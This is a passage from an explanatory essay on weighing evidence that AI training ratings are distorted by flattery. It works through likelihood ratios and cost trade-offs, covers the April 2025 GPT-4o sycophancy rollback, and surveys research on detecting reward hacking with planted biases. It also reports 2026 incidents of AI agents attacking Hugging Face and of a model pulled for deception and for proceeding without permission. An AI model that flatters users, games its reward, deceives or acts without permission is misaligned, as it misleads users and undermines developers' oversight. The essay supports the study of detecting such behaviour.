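Another remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests then has to meet a 0.25% level, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm just under 5%. However, the tests miss more distortion, because the power of each one falls from 80% to about 41%. Restoring power to 80% takes about 90% more ratings.

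### When a test finds nothing

The absence of a sign has a likelihood ratio too. Suppose a test raises an alarm in 10% of cases with distortion and 2% of cases without it. An alarm has a ratio of 5, but no alarm has a ratio of 0.90/0.98, or 0.92, which lowers a 10% probability of distortion only to 9.3%. A clean result on the public sycophancy tests that Williams and colleagues tried on their manipulative models may be similarly weak evidence, since the models' scores often barely changed.

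A test that nobody ran has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence either way. Reviewers can easily forget this when a review ends with a list of passed tests, because the list leaves out the tests that nobody ran.

### Where the ratios could come from

The figures above are invented, so a developer would need to measure real ones. It could do this by training systems to be persuasive to a known degree and counting how often each sign appears. For example, it could reward 20 systems for winning raters' approval of wrong answers and another 20 for being correct. If a sign appears in the ratings of 12 systems in the first group and four in the second, its ratio is 3.

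Even this expensive experiment would give only a rough answer. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.2 to 7.7, so a batch with a 10% starting probability could end up at 11% to 46%. The ratio also depends on how persuasive the systems are. Extreme cases are easier to detect, so a ratio measured on them would be too high for a system that has become only slightly more persuasive.

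Researchers have begun to build such graded systems for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tuned three language models on data in which 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the examples showed reward hacking. The paper trained its detector only on models from the 0% and 100% conditions, so the mixtures tested it on degrees of reward hacking it had not seen, but not on persuasion.

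*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer. Its researchers planted biases in six training runs, including rewards for self-praise and for a certain tone, and recorded when each model began to exploit them. Exploitation began at step 68 in one run with a tone bias and at step 478 in one with a self-praise bias. The detectors had to infer the problem without seeing the planted rewards. A developer could use the earlier part of each run as the undistorted comparison, but six runs are very few. A detector that caught five of the six might have a true detection rate anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%.

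Larger collections contain little about flattery. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines 92,761 items from 11 public datasets. Sycophancy appears only in its multiple-choice items, so the benchmark can't show how often a sign accompanies flattery in ordinary written answers.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes a framework that merges several detectors into one score to assess overall risk. A combined score can avoid double counting if the developer measures how often each value of the score occurs in distorted and in sound systems. This is easier than measuring every combination of signs, since ten signs can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations. But, as with the sleeper-agent probe, a ratio measured on planted faults may not hold for faults that arise from real ratings.

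### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced a real decision of this kind when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI first explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then described what it had known before release in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

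The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| Evidence before release | What OpenAI reported | Would flattery alone produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Results generally looked good | Yes, since no launch test tracked sycophancy |
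| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Yes |
| Thumbs up and thumbs down | One of the measures used in such trials, with no separate figures published | Yes, and training had rewarded it |
| Expert testers | Some felt the model was "slightly" off | Yes, but so could other changes of tone |

The user trial couldn't distinguish flattery from improvement, because people may like a model for either reason. According to four employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return daily. The model's flattery could have produced both results, so they aren't independent evidence that it improved. Thumbs-up ratings were even weaker evidence. Training had rewarded the model for earning them, so an increase would have shown that the training worked, not that the answers were better.

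The expert testers' unease was the only sign that pointed towards flattery. Suppose this unease was four times as likely with a flattering model as with a sound one, while the good results from users and offline tests were equally likely with both. If the probability of a problem was 10% beforehand, the combined evidence would have raised it to about 31%. The figures are invented, but they show why the good results were not a reason to dismiss the testers' unease.

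Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users in over-the-top language, and that it created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. A complaint about sycophancy deserves more weight than a feeling that something is off, because others can check it. Giving such a complaint a ratio of 10 instead of 4 would have raised the probability to 53%.

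OpenAI considered withholding the update because of these concerns, but launched it because users in the trial had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. After the release, users complained of absurd flattery. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". The question in effect had a known answer, and OpenAI could have asked the model many like it before launch. Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

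By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates, which included the restored version, were too sycophantic. Comparing the new model only with that version would therefore have understated how much the new model flattered people.

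### What the GPT-4o case leaves unproven

The case is good evidence that users' approval can help launch a sycophantic model, but weaker evidence that their ratings caused the sycophancy. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes may have contributed. Employees later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that teams had traced the sycophancy to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's two reports contain no experiment that would confirm this, such as retraining the model without the thumbs reward and comparing the two versions.

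Users' feedback may also have influenced the model in other ways. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* describes how researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained GPT-4o updates on their choices. Removing only the thumbs reward might therefore not have removed the influence of users' approval.

The reports also do not show that flattery distorted any rating, since they describe no experiment that varied the wording. Some users may have enjoyed the warmer style, and the people who complained were not a random sample. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This suggests that users may have tired of the flattery, but OpenAI did not publish second ratings from the people in the trial.

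Users' continued enthusiasm for a model wouldn't show whether it had distorted their ratings. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested, and the company responded by restoring access for paying subscribers. The protesters may have valued the model's real help, its flattery or both.

### Choosing between keeping, checking and discarding

The comparison of costs described earlier for a single rating also works for a whole batch. Suppose training on a distorted batch of ratings does 100 units of damage and throwing away a sound batch costs 20. The developer can also spend 2 units on having new raters judge a sample, then discard the batch if the sample looks distorted. The check catches distortion 80% of the time and wrongly condemns a sound batch 5% of the time. If $p$ is the probability of distortion, the expected costs are

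$$\text{keep} = 100p, \qquad \text{discard} = 20(1-p), \qquad \text{re-rate} = 2 + 20p + (1-p)$$

The last formula adds the price of the check, the damage from distortion it misses, and the cost of sound batches it condemns.

| Probability of distortion | Keep | Re-rate a sample | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, before any signs | 10 | 4.9 | 18 |
| 36%, if the three signs share a source | 36 | 9.8 | 12.9 |
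| 73%, if they are independent | 73 | 16.8 | 5.5 |

With these costs, re-rating a sample costs least when the probability of distortion is between about 4% and 44%. Counting the raters' tiredness three times would therefore lead the developer to discard a batch that only needed re-rating. At this base rate, re-rating a sample is worthwhile even before any sign appears, so the developer should do it routinely.

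Stopping a release or a training run costs more than re-rating, but the developer can resume later. The harm from releasing a bad model is harder to undo once people have acted on its advice. In the GPT-4o example, with a 31% chance of a problem, waiting would have been the better choice if a bad release did more than 2.25 times as much damage as a needless delay. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the damage could easily have been that large.

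The developer should choose the threshold before seeing the results of a user trial. Otherwise, good results would tempt the developer to demand more evidence from the experts who object.

### What developers do in practice

Ten days before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two thresholds, High and Critical, for capabilities that could cause severe harm. Systems that reach High must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. The framework tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI removed persuasion risks from the framework and left them to its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

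After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on qualitative signals even when user trials looked good. This policy addresses the mistake with GPT-4o, but OpenAI didn't specify how strong the signals have to be.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a sycophancy score, where lower is better, of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The section on sycophancy does not give a score that would have blocked the launch. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so part of the improvement could come from the model learning to avoid only the flattery that the scoring method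 detects. Independent human judgements would help to rule this out.

In 2026 OpenAI stopped training runs and a release over other kinds of misbehaviour. After its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept larger runs on hold for longer and restarted one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of deception and was more prone to go ahead without permission.

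OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposed guidelines include manual review of training data, blocking thresholds for models that recognise when someone is testing them, and monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The article doesn't mention a threshold for distorted ratings. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. A developer could check a sample of the ratings during the first review, before many people depend on the model.
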